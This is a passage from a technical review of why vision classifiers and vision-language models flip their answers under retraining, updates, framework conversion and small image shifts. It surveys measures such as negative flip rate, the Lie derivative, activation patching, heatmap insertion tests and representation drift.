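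Leaving just one image out of the training set had a similar effect. The networks disagreed on 3.4% of the clothing images and 4.2% of the tissue images. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points for clothing and 0.3 for tissue, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would have thought they were interchangeable.

Black and colleagues propose letting several networks vote and withholding the answer if the vote is too close. A statistical test checks whether the leading label's advantage over the runner-up could be due to chance. At a 5% significance level, a system of five networks never answers, because even a 5 to 0 vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% if the two labels are equally likely. With ten networks, a vote of 9 to 1 passes the test, but 8 to 2 doesn't.

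Groups of ten networks never gave conflicting answers on either test set. They withheld an answer for 5.9% of the clothing images and 3.2% of the tissue images, and groups of 20 did so for 3.6% and 1.9%. The method makes the answers repeatable, but if most of the networks make the same mistake, the system will repeat it.

Disagreement can be more common on ImageNet. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report that two ResNet-152 networks with different initial weights were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the validation pictures. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, a random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label about half as often.

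### Updates that introduce new mistakes

Replacing one of those ResNet-152s with the other would be an update that leaves accuracy unchanged. Yan and colleagues estimate that it would make 5.2% of the answers go from right to wrong, half of the 10.4% that would change. The true share is lower if some of those changes are from one wrong label to another.

The negative flip rate, the share of pictures that one network gets right and a second gets wrong, has been measured directly for smaller networks. It was 6.4% between two ResNet-18s with error rates of about 30%. If their errors were independent, it would have been 0.698 × 0.303, or about 21%, so the two networks mostly fail on the same pictures.

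Better models also introduce new errors. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, yet 4.9% of the answers went from right to wrong. About 9.3% must have gone from wrong to right, so there was roughly one new mistake for every two corrections. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software, where the owner of a collection will notice each new mistake on an old picture even if the total number of mistakes has fallen.

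Their remedy penalises the new network during training when its scores depart from those of the old one. They made the penalty six times as strong for pictures that the old network got right. For the move to ResNet-50, this lowered the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9%, while the error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.5%.

The penalty helped much less when the update also increased the number of labels from 500 to 1,000. The flip rate was 8.1% without the penalty and 7.1% at best with it. Some of those flips are hard to avoid, because the new network has 500 more labels to confuse with the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a newer method for updates that add labels. It tries to preserve the margins on the old labels.

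### Moving a model to other software

Developers often train a network in one framework, such as TensorFlow, and run it in another. In principle, the converter only has to copy the weights and rebuild the layers. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) tested four converted models with the same weights as the originals. In most cases accuracy stayed the same, but converting a ResNet-20 from TensorFlow to Microsoft's CNTK lowered it from 82.66% to 74.35%, so at least 8.3% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong.

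A disagreement about rounding can be enough to cause such a loss. In a standard ResNet, a pooling layer slides a window of three positions, with a stride of two, over a map 112 positions wide with one extra position on each side. The number of outputs should be

(112 + 2 − 3) ÷ 2 + 1 = 56.5.

When a layer's output size works out to a fraction between 56 and 57, some software rounds it down and some rounds it up. Rounding up adds a row and a column that the network never had in training. In *SysNoise*, rounding up lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 2.40 points and ResNet-50 by 1.24 points, a larger drop than any change of number format caused in either network.

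*Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) checks conversions by feeding random inputs to the original and the converted network and recording the largest difference d between corresponding outputs. A classifier's label can't change if its margin exceeds 2d, by the limit on flips mentioned above. The tester should measure d on real pictures, since random inputs may not trigger the same errors.

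Faulty conversions are common enough that researchers study them specifically. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examines converters for ONNX, a file format for exchanging models between frameworks. Louloudakis and colleagues have worked on locating faults in converted image-recognition models.

### Finding the stage responsible

A phone app and a server may give different answers for the same photograph because of any of these causes, or several at once. To separate them, the tester changes one stage while holding the others fixed. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) uses this procedure for Inception V3, and Kasa and colleagues use it for text classifiers. For a vision model, the steps could be:

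| Step | Hold fixed | Change | A flip points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything, including the batch | nothing | random sampling or unstable software |
| 2 | file, weights, arithmetic | decoder, then resizing, then colour conversion | preprocessing |
| 3 | final pixel array, weights, framework | batch size, then number format, then hardware | rounding |
| 4 | final pixel array, weights, number format | framework | conversion |
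| 5 | final pixel array, framework, number format | weights | retraining or an update |

The most useful thing to save is the array of pixels that enters the network. If the app and the server agree when given the same array, the disagreement came from preprocessing. If they still disagree, the tester can skip the decoders and compare the weights and the arithmetic, then the outputs of individual layers.

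Testing each change only by itself can be misleading, because the changes interact. In *SysNoise*, using 8-bit numbers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 points when added to other changes. The tester should therefore also start from the complete app and restore the server's settings one by one. If the two directions give different results, part of the effect is due to the combination of changes rather than to any single stage.

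Tracking individual pictures also helps, since a repair may remove some flips and create others. The tester should check accuracy too. Kasa and colleagues did this and excluded 22 of their 180 models for scoring too close to chance.

### What a remote user cannot fix

Someone who sends pictures to a model over the internet controls only part of this process. The user can shrink a picture to the recommended size and upload it as a PNG instead of a JPEG. Some services also let users set the temperature to 0. But the provider's software may resize the picture again, and the user can't choose which other requests share the batch, which processor runs the model or which number format it uses. The user also can't stop the provider from replacing the model's weights.

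Routines that don't depend on the batch size would help, but only partly. *DiFR* (2025) notes that they give identical results if the model, software and device stay the same, but real services often mix several kinds of processor and software. It concludes that outside checks will probably have to remain statistical and allow for harmless numerical differences.

The simplest check for a user is to send every unaltered picture twice. If 3% of the answers change between identical requests and 5% change when the second picture is a shifted copy, the shift can't be responsible for the whole 5%. Alternating the two kinds of request keeps an update halfway through the test from affecting only one kind. Repeating the identical requests for several weeks may reveal that the service has changed, but the user may not be able to tell whether the cause is a new model, a new decoder or a new processor.

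## Which part of the network causes the inconsistency?

Saving the pixel array can show that a flip began inside the network, but not in which of its dozens of layers. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on intermediate layers and found that those on deeper layers were less stable, but this doesn't show how much each layer adds to the instability. Researchers can test this more directly by calculating each layer's share of the change in the output, or by altering an internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

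### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, worked out how to calculate these shares. They start from the rule that the output of an equivariant function moves with its input. To check a function f, one can shift the image by a small distance t, apply f, shift the output back by t and subtract the output for the original image. The result is zero if f is equivariant. The Lie derivative is this result divided by t, as t approaches zero:

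L f(x) = lim (t → 0) [ shift₋ₜ( f(shiftₜ(x)) ) − f(x) ] ÷ t

It is the rate at which the output departs from the expected transformation. For rotation, t is an angle, and the formula turns the image instead of shifting it.

A classifier's probabilities have no position, so nothing needs to be shifted back, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the probabilities change as the image shifts. Suppose a shift of 0.01 pixels lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.600 to 0.598 and raises that of "husky" from 0.400 to 0.402. The rates are about −0.2 and +0.2 per pixel.

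To get a single number for a network, Gruver and colleagues define the local equivariance error (LEE):

LEE(f) = average over images of ‖L f(x)‖² ÷ number of outputs

For the wolf picture alone, this is (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.04.

If the Lie derivative is zero for every image and every direction, the function is equivariant to shifts of any size, because a long shift is a series of tiny ones. Real networks don't reach zero, and a low average Lie derivative is weak evidence of how they handle a shift by half the image.

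The LEE alone doesn't predict flips either. At the rates in the example, the gap between "wolf" and "husky" shrinks by 0.4 per pixel, so a gap of 0.2 would close after half a pixel if the rates stayed constant. If the probabilities had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the gap would take two pixels to close at the same rates.

### Splitting the error between layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, like an ordinary derivative. If the network first applies a layer h and then a layer f,

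L(f∘h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + df · (L h)(x)

The first term is the error that f makes itself. The second is the error that h made earlier, multiplied by df, the matrix that describes how strongly each output of f responds to each of its inputs. Applying the rule repeatedly to a network of N layers gives

L(network) = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N

where Cᵢ is layer i's own error after all later layers have amplified or weakened it. A layer that badly breaks equivariance may therefore contribute little, if the later layers hardly respond to what it got wrong.

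The layers' contributions add up exactly to the total error, but their sizes can add up to more because opposing contributions cancel. Suppose a network has two layers and one output. The first layer's error is 0.3, and the second layer doubles it, so the first layer contributes 0.6. The second layer's own error is −0.5, so the total is 0.1. Gruver and colleagues plot only the size of each contribution, not its direction. In this example, the sizes add up to 1.1, eleven times the true total.

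Fixing the second layer alone would raise the error from 0.1 to 0.6, because that layer had been cancelling most of the first layer's error. Someone who saw only the sizes of the layers' contributions, without their signs, might expect the same fix to cut the error by almost half. The breakdown is a good guide to which operations to examine, but finding out whether a repair helps requires testing the repaired network.

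### How aliasing moves detail the wrong way

Gruver and colleagues also show how much error aliasing produces. Let fₛ be the number of samples across a picture's width and n the number of waves in a pattern across the same width. After sampling, the pattern appears with the frequency

Alias(n) = n mod fₛ, if this is less than fₛ/2

Alias(n) = (n mod fₛ) − fₛ, if n mod fₛ is more than fₛ/2

With eight samples, a pattern of six waves gives 6 mod 8 = 6, which is more than 4, so it appears at frequency 6 − 8 = −2. The samples look like a pattern of two waves, and the minus sign means its phase runs in the opposite direction.

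A shift by a distance b should move a pattern of six waves through 6b cycles. If software has only the eight samples to shift, the pattern moves through −2b cycles instead. For the true six-wave pattern, this is a third of the intended shift, in the opposite direction. A coarser pattern of three waves moves correctly, so the fine and coarse detail no longer move together.

For a horizontal shift at speed v, the squared size of the resulting error is

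‖L‖² = (2π)² · v² · Σₙ Hₙ² · (Alias(n) − n)²

where Hₙ is the strength of the pattern with n waves. The pattern of three waves contributes nothing, because its frequency doesn't change. For six waves the last factor is (−2 − 6)² = 64. It is also 64 for five waves, which appear at frequency −3. Between the limit of 4 and a frequency of 12, only the strength of the detail matters.

The same formula explains why nonlinear operations such as ReLU can cause errors. ReLU creates fine detail that can exceed the limit, which causes an error when a map of responses shifts by a fraction of a position, but not when it shifts by a whole number of positions. A one-pixel shift of the picture becomes a half-position shift after the first stride of two, so the nonlinear operations that follow can contribute to ordinary one-pixel flips. Gruver and colleagues show that a measure misses this source of error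 if it shifts each layer's input only by whole positions.

### Strides, nonlinearities and patches

Gruver and colleagues applied the breakdown to pretrained networks. In convolutional networks, downsampling and nonlinear operations produced much of the error. In vision transformers, the largest source was the initial conversion of the image into patches, and the rest was spread fairly evenly over layer normalisation, attention and the layers that transform each token separately. Both results fit the earlier account of strides, because the patch grid acts as a very large stride.

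For ResNet-50, the shares were almost the same when the picture was rotated or resized as when it was shifted. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of all these errors, because a fault specific to shifts would have given a different breakdown for rotation. But the layer profiles average over only 20 pictures and describe networks from 2022 or earlier.

The comparison of whole networks is much larger, covering 410 classifiers. The more accurate ones tended to have a lower error under shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. Enlarging the model or its training set reduced the error more than adding Zhang's 2019 blur to ResNet-50 did. A better training recipe for ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, reduced the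 error about as much as the blur did. That recipe included mixing pictures together during training, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

Some of this link with accuracy may come from confidence. Gruver and colleagues measure the layer contributions on the probabilities, and a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the scores do. In a classifier with two labels,

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × rate of change of the score gap

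The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the whole-network error is measured in the same way, a very confident network can look 25 times as stable as an undecided one whose scores change just as fast. Two other measures showed similar trends. One was a count of labels that stayed the same under shifts of up to ten pixels. But a label is also less likely to change when the top score leads by a wide margin, so this check doesn't rule out confidence as the explanation. Repeating the comparison on pictures where the networks are equally confident would settle whether it is.

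The error was higher on test pictures than on training pictures, and highest on medical images, which resembled neither. It increased by a similar amount in convolutional networks and transformers. We would expect this pattern if both learn much of their stability from their training pictures, as Azulay and Weiss argued for convolutional networks.

### Changing the visual tokens

A breakdown by layer describes what happens under tiny shifts, but it doesn't show whether a particular internal change is enough to alter an answer. An intervention tests this by changing one internal state while keeping the weights, the picture and the question fixed.

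In *TIVS* (2026), Qiao, Zeng and colleagues intervened on TinyLLaVA, a small VLM, at the point where the tokens leave the vision encoder. The model answered 192 yes-or-no questions about which objects were in 32 pictures. Some of the interventions only changed the order of the tokens, others rounded their values, and others replaced them with random values that had a similar mean and spread. The results were:

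| Change to the visual tokens | Accuracy | Change in points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | – | – |
| Random order (average of three) | 78.99% | −0.17 | 4.69% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.65% | −0.52 | 3.65% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 65.62% | −13.54 | 33.33% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 48.96% | −30.21 | 50.00% |
| Random values, same mean and spread per feature | 54.17% | −25.00 | 41.67% |

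With yes-or-no questions, every flip changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, so the counts can be recovered from the percentages. The three random orders produced 27 flips in total, 14 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. These flips must have arisen after the encoder, because the tokens were reordered only once the encoder had finished, and their values stayed the same.

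Two things may explain why reordering had only a small effect. The encoder adds position codes before it processes the patches, so a token may still carry information about where its patch was. The questions were also about which objects were present, and answering those often doesn't require knowing the layout. On 48 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, reordering lowered the number of correct answers from 32 to 29.

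Rounding the visual tokens to 4 bits did far more damage. It made 77 of the 152 right answers wrong and corrected 19 of the 40 wrong ones, about half in each case. Tossing a coin for each question would give the same result on average. Answering "no" to every question could also produce similar figures if the original answers had been evenly split between "yes" and "no", so the flip rate alone can't distinguish random answers from a fixed one. The model's weights were not rounded, so these results don't show how a model with 4-bit weights would behave.

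The rounding method probably made the damage worse. Qiao and colleagues place 2ᴮ evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest value in a picture's tokens, where B is the number of bits. Suppose most values lie between −1 and 1, but a few extreme values widen the range to between −10 and 20. With 4 bits, the 16 levels are 30/15 = 2 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values are rounded to 0. With 8 bits, the levels are about 0.12 apart, and most of the differences between values remain. Another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, kept its accuracy on 48 questions at 8 and 6 bits, although in that test the rounding came later, just before the language model.

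The experiment with random values has a similar complication, since it could have failed either because the language model needs the exact tokens or because the values moved so far. Qiao and colleagues therefore added random noise that moved the tokens equally far. The unaltered model answered 48 questions with 87.5% accuracy. The noise lowered this to 58.3%, and mixing the tokens while preserving their mean and all their correlations lowered it to 47.9%. Most of the drop comes from the size of the disturbance, whatever its form, and the two results differ by only five questions.

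All of these results come from a small sample. The 4.69% is an average of nine flips per random order. Each picture has six questions, so the flips may not be independent. The 95% interval for the accuracy change of −0.17 points runs from −3.47 to +3.30. TinyLLaVA's language model has only 1.1 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### Activation patching

These interventions change the tokens in artificial ways. Activation patching is better for explaining a flip between a picture and its shifted copy because it uses values that the network computes for those two pictures. The tester runs the network on both pictures and stores the internal values, then runs it on the copy again while overwriting some of its values with those from the original. If the original answer returns, removing the difference in those values is enough to undo the flip.

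In an invented example, the score for "wolf" minus the score for "husky" is the sum of three parts:

| Run | Channel A | Channel B | Everything else | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | wolf |
| Shifted copy | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | husky |
| Copy with the original's channel A | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | wolf |
| Copy with the original's channel B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | husky |
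| Original with the copy's channel A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | husky |

Patching channel A restores "wolf", and patching channel B doesn't. The last row shows the reverse test, in which the change in channel A is enough to cause the flip. Both directions are worth testing because channels in a real network interact, so the two results may disagree. For instance, each of two channels might restore the answer on its own, or it might take both together.

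The tester has to patch only part of what the later layers receive, such as some of the channels, the tokens near the border or the output of a single attention layer. Overwriting everything would restore the original answer at every layer, because the rest of the network would then repeat the original calculation, so the test could not locate the source of the inconsistency. The same problem arises when the tester overwrites all the visual tokens in a VLM that receives the picture only through them.

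Patching is harder when the two pictures differ by a shift. After a one-pixel shift, the same edge may lie halfway between two positions in a deep layer, so the stored map doesn't line up with the new one. Patching it in can create a seam between old and new values, and the seam alone can change the answer. A useful control is to patch the same part between two pictures that got the same answer. If the answer often changes there too, the patch itself is disturbing the network.

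Even values computed from the right picture can disrupt a later stage that wasn't trained on them. Qiao and colleagues fed TinyLLaVA tokens from different layers of its own encoder. Accuracy was 87.5% with tokens from the second-to-last layer, which the model normally uses, but 68.8% with those from the last layer and 58.3% with those from six layers before the usual one. The tokens may still have contained the picture's information, but the next stage had learned to use it in a different form.

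### Weaknesses that come with the backbone

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, asked the coarser question of whether a classifier inherits its weaknesses from its backbone. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones on four image datasets. For some classifiers, they kept the backbone's weights fixed and trained only new final layers, while for others they updated all the weights.

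They then made slight alterations to pictures using only the public backbone, not the finished classifiers. The altered pictures misled those classifiers nearly as often as pictures made with full knowledge of them. They also misled them more often than pictures made by a method that could only query the classifier. This last comparison is weak because the method was limited to ten queries per picture, and the paper gives the usual number as between 1,000 and 100,000.

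This result is expected for a classifier that keeps the backbone's weights. It computes the same representation as the public backbone, so a change to that representation also reaches the classifier's final layers. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the alterations worked even when further training had changed all the weights, which suggests that such training leaves much of the weakness in place.

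Arakelyan's thesis presents this as evidence about opaque internal procedures. The experiment locates a weakness in the backbone that the classifiers share, but the backbone is nearly the whole network. The experiment doesn't show whether the strides, the nonlinear operations or the learned weights are responsible. Each reported comparison also involves only one backbone. To show that a weakness is specific to that backbone, one would need to try alterations built from an unrelated backbone and find that they work less well.

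Nobody meets such alterations by accident, so they may be irrelevant to ordinary inconsistency. A search can make an alteration far more powerful than a random one of the same size. Suppose a score depends equally on each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, and every number changes by the same tiny amount. If the directions of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of one change. If a search makes every change push the score in the same direction, the score moves by 150,528 times that effect, which is about 388 times as far as with random changes.

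So the success rates can't stand in for flip rates. They also include pictures that the classifier got wrong before the alteration, because Arakelyan and colleagues count every altered picture that gets a wrong label. The experiment is still evidence that certain directions of change lead to errors and that classifiers share these directions through the backbone. It doesn't show whether a one-pixel shift moves a picture in those directions, but comparing how the two kinds of change move the representation could answer that.

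Another possible cause is the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that training pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice, and that a network relying on these patterns changes its answer when a small alteration reverses them. In their best-known experiment, they altered pictures so that a network assigned them to another class, relabelled them with that class and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance.

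This view is compatible with the backbone result, since a backbone could be passing on patterns that it learned from its training pictures. If backbones of the same design had different weaknesses after training on different pictures, that would suggest the weaknesses come at least partly from the pictures. For one-pixel flips, however, the data can't be the whole explanation. When Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on the same pictures, the one without subsampling never flipped. The design therefore determined whether flips could occur in that experiment, though predictive patterns in the data may help determine which pictures flip.

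### What heatmaps leave out

A common way to explain a model's answer is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the answer most. Comparing the heatmaps of a picture and its shifted copy may not explain why the answer changed, because a heatmap only shows where the evidence is in the picture, and the cause may lie in how a layer processed that evidence.

Researchers usually test a heatmap by insertion. Software starts with a blank picture, adds pixels in order from the heatmap's highest-ranked to its lowest, and records how the probability of the original label rises. A high average probability means that the highlighted pixels are enough to produce that label. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, suspected that the model might process the partial pictures differently from the full one and still produce the same label.

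Researchers created heatmaps optimised only for the insertion score. On ImageNet pictures, these scored 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, while the best of eleven existing methods scored 0.487 and 0.566. The optimised heatmaps were fragmented and hard to interpret. The same kind of optimisation could also make the networks predict a chosen object from an all-black picture, and it succeeded in more than 92% of attempts on every network tested.

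To check the internal route, Zhang and McMillan intervened on the channels in one of the network's last blocks. For each complete picture, they set channels to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the label's probability most, until the probability had fallen by more than half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still at zero and calculated

ρ = insertion score without the channels ÷ insertion score with them

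Ordinary heatmaps kept between 36% and 46% of their score. The complete picture's probability had also fallen by more than half, so this loss is about what one would expect if the partial pictures relied on the same channels. The optimised heatmaps kept 79% with VGG16 and 82% with ResNet-50. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method, so having fewer channels did not by itself cause the loss.

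The heatmaps that scored best on the standard test were those that depended least on the channels behind the original answer. Even without those channels, they would have scored about 0.58 and 0.70, more than any of the existing methods with the network intact. Zhang and McMillan then restricted the optimisation so that it couldn't push the internal values further from those of the complete picture. The strictest version lowered ρ to 36% and 42% and still scored slightly higher on insertion than the existing methods.

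Zhang and McMillan's evidence is strongest for heatmaps optimised for the test, and it doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps are misleading in the same way. Setting channels to zero can also put a network into a state it never reaches with real pictures, and they did not try activation patching as an alternative. On a small vision transformer, where they masked tokens instead of channels, ρ was 45% for the optimised heatmaps and 46% to 47% for two existing methods, so the check barely separated them.

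Models that give similar answers can also produce different heatmaps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict people's authenticity ratings of AI-generated pictures. They used six pretrained backbones and trained ten versions of the final layers on each. Several designs predicted the ratings about equally well. Their heatmaps were mostly stable between versions with the same backbone but agreed only weakly between backbones.

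Weak agreement between the heatmaps means that a heatmap from one network is poor evidence about why another network's answer flipped. The heatmaps could all still be right, because different networks may use different parts of a picture to reach the same answer. VGG16 and VGG19 seemed to work differently from the other networks, since they predicted authenticity mainly by tracking the quality of the pictures.

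The stability within a backbone is also limited evidence, because Re Depaolini and Hasson kept each backbone's weights fixed. The ten versions differed only in their final layers and training pictures. Retraining the whole network each time would be a harder test.

A simpler problem for a one-pixel shift is resolution. Grad-CAM, one of the methods Re Depaolini and Hasson used, builds its heatmap from a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the picture. In ResNet-50, that layer has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 picture, so each position stands for a 32 by 32 block of pixels. Such a coarse heatmap can show that the network responded to the dog's head rather than the grass, but not which edge fell between two samples.

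## Can the processing change while the answer stays the same?

A test that counts only flips misses changes in processing that leave the answer the same. With Zhang and McMillan's optimised heatmaps, networks gave the same label while relying much less on the channels behind the original answer. In February 2026, Wani and colleagues also reported that ordinary alterations can move a VLM's representation a long way without changing its answer, which they call hidden instability.

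They tested eight VLMs from three families (Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3) on three benchmarks. SEEDBench contains multiple-choice questions about pictures, and MMMU has harder ones from many academic subjects, some with several pictures. POPE tests whether models can tell if an object is present, and in the version they used, many of the questions are about absent objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. Each model's answer was the option with the highest score.

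The most detailed results on SEEDBench are for Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered 61.7% of the questions correctly on unaltered pictures. The last two columns count altered copies of about 3,500 pictures.

| Alteration | Copies per picture | Flip rate | Image vulnerability | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift, up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 694 | 618 |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% | 725 | 642 |
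| Shrinking and enlarging again | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 95 | 106 |
| Shrinking and adding a border | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 232 | 181 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% | 390 | 262 |
| Answer-like text | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 685 | 881 |

The model's answer flipped under at least one alteration for 37.6% of pictures. This figure includes flips caused by the painted text, so the share for the other alterations is probably lower. Rotation changed about 850 answers but reduced accuracy by only 1.8 points. About 200 of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

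### Distance at five points

To see what happened inside the model, Wani and colleagues read the representation from the last layer of the language model, once for the original picture and once for the copy. Their main measure is the cosine distance,

1 − (e · e′) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖e′‖).

For the representations (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product e · e′ is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

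They took readings at five points. Two come just before the model starts to answer, with or without the answer options in the prompt. The other three average over the words of the answer, when the model answers an open question, picks an option or answers in its own words with the options in view. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the average distances were:

| Reading | Shift | Rotation | Answer-like text |
|---|---|---|---|
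| Before the answer, no options | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| Before the answer, with options | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Open answer | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Choice of an option | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Own words, options in view | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Readings taken before the answer are the easiest to interpret, because once the model starts writing, different wording changes the average even if the meaning is the same.

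### Is 0.18 a long way?

Wani and colleagues compare these distances with the distance between unrelated pictures, which averages 0.228 when the model answers in its own words. Shifting a picture moved its representation by 4.1% of that distance, rotating it by 8.8%, and painting answer-like text on it by 77.7%.

They also calculate Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. It was −3.88 for shifts, so shifted copies were almost always closer to the original than an unrelated picture would be. For painted text it was only −0.34, and the two sets of distances overlapped heavily.

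The 77.7% figure is the most striking evidence for hidden instability, but it comes from the least suitable reading. The label depends on the option scores, whereas this reading depends on what the model writes freely, so the model may have written a different answer even when the label stayed the same. Wani and colleagues warn that this reading also reflects variation in the generated text. The average also includes copies whose label flipped. A fairer test would use only the copies with an unchanged label and take the reading before the answer, but the published comparisons with unrelated pictures cover only readings of the answer.

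The result is also much weaker in Gemma 3. By the same measure, painted text moved the representation 18% as far as an unrelated picture did in the 4B model, and 21% as far in the 12B model. Yet the text flipped Gemma-3-4B's answers about as often as Qwen3-VL-2B's (20.3% against 19.2%). The size of the drift therefore poorly predicts which of two models will flip its answers more often.

### Dirichlet energy

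An average over a whole picture can hide changes in how its parts fit together. Wani and colleagues therefore also measure Dirichlet energy, which shows how much neighbouring patches differ in the model's vision tokens. If z_a and z_b are the representations of two neighbouring patches,

E = Σ ‖z_a − z_b‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours.

A grid of two by two patches has four such pairs: top, bottom, left and right. In this invented example, each patch has a single number:

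| Top row | Bottom row | Squared differences | Energy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 2 | 6.5 |

Swapping the two numbers in the bottom row doubles the energy without changing the average. Adding 5 to every patch raises the average by 5 but leaves the energy the same. The two measures can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

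In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts raised the energy by 10.3 on average, while painted text lowered it by 33.9 and rotation by 72.7. The standard deviations were 67, 60 and 100, so individual pictures varied widely. The change in energy would hardly help predict whether an answer had flipped. Wani and colleagues say that flips came with larger changes, but for shifts the average was 15.3 among flips against 10.3 overall, a difference of less than a tenth of the standard deviation. For rotation, the change was smaller among flips (−66.8 against −72.7 overall).

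The energy doesn't always change in the same direction either, since rotation raised it by 17.7 in Gemma 3 on MMMU. For shifts, crops, rescaling and rotation, the averages and standard deviations were identical in the 4B and 12B models, which suggests that they share a vision encoder. But the 12B model flipped more often, with flips on 15.9% of rotated copies compared with 12.9% for the 4B model. If the encoder is the same, the extra flips must arise in the later stages.

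Wani and colleagues correlated the change in energy with the representation drift, using only copies that flipped. The correlation was 0.057 for shifts, 0.065 for rotation and 0.149 for rescaling. Even for rescaling, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. These correlations relate two internal measures to each other, so they can't show whether either one predicts flips.

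### When a representation ought to move

A representation that records where an object is has to change when the object moves, so that change is not a fault. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula could recover object positions from DINOv3's representation, with an average correlation of about 0.94 between estimated and true positions. This would be impossible if the representation never changed when an object moved.

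The same applies to rotation. Qiu and colleagues found that, in all four vision encoders they tested, the representations of a character and its rotated copy became less similar as the angle grew. The similarity fell most steeply in DINOv2, and a linear classifier also identified the angle most accurately from DINOv2's representations (93.3% correct, against 78.3% for SigLIP, the lowest). Results from only four encoders prove little, but they are what we would expect if much of the change in the representations encodes the angle.

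The information also reaches the point just before the answer, where Wani and colleagues took two of their readings. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs two views of an object on a turntable and asked how far it had turned. In three models, a linear classifier applied just before the answer detected without error whether the object had turned, and it distinguished small, medium and large turns better than the models' own answers did. However, the models had been asked about rotation, and less of this information might be present when the question is about something else.

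A representation can also drift in a regular way. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) tests how well a single linear map predicts DINOv2's representation of an altered picture from its representation of the original. The map accounted for 79% of the variation after a ten-pixel shift and 45% after a 30-degree rotation. A high figure could mean that the representation changed predictably or that it hardly changed.

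Suppose a representation has three numbers and the model's score is the first minus the second. If the representation changes from (3, 1, 5) to (3, 1, 9), it has moved by 4, but the score is still 2. The third number might record the angle of the picture, which is irrelevant to a question about colour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can support the same task while differing in information irrelevant to it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows a related effect in simple linear networks, where a later layer can compensate for a change in an earlier one.

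In a good model, the representation should often change while the answer stays the same. To show a fault, a tester would need evidence that the change brings the model closer to giving a different answer.

### Does more drift mean more flips?

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) had already looked for such evidence in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, using nearly the same alterations. For hundreds of cases, they took one altered input that changed the answer and one that didn't, then compared how far each had shifted the model's internal values in every layer. The inputs that changed the answer caused larger shifts on average. But for altered pictures, the difference shrank in the last layers, which surprised the researchers because those layers are closest to the changed answer.

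Jung and colleagues found no such gap. Alterations that flipped the answer moved the internal values by 15.2 on average, and those that didn't moved them by 15.6, though the two groups moved the values in different directions. The two studies used different models, alterations and layers, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but distance alone is evidently not a reliable sign of whether the answer changed.

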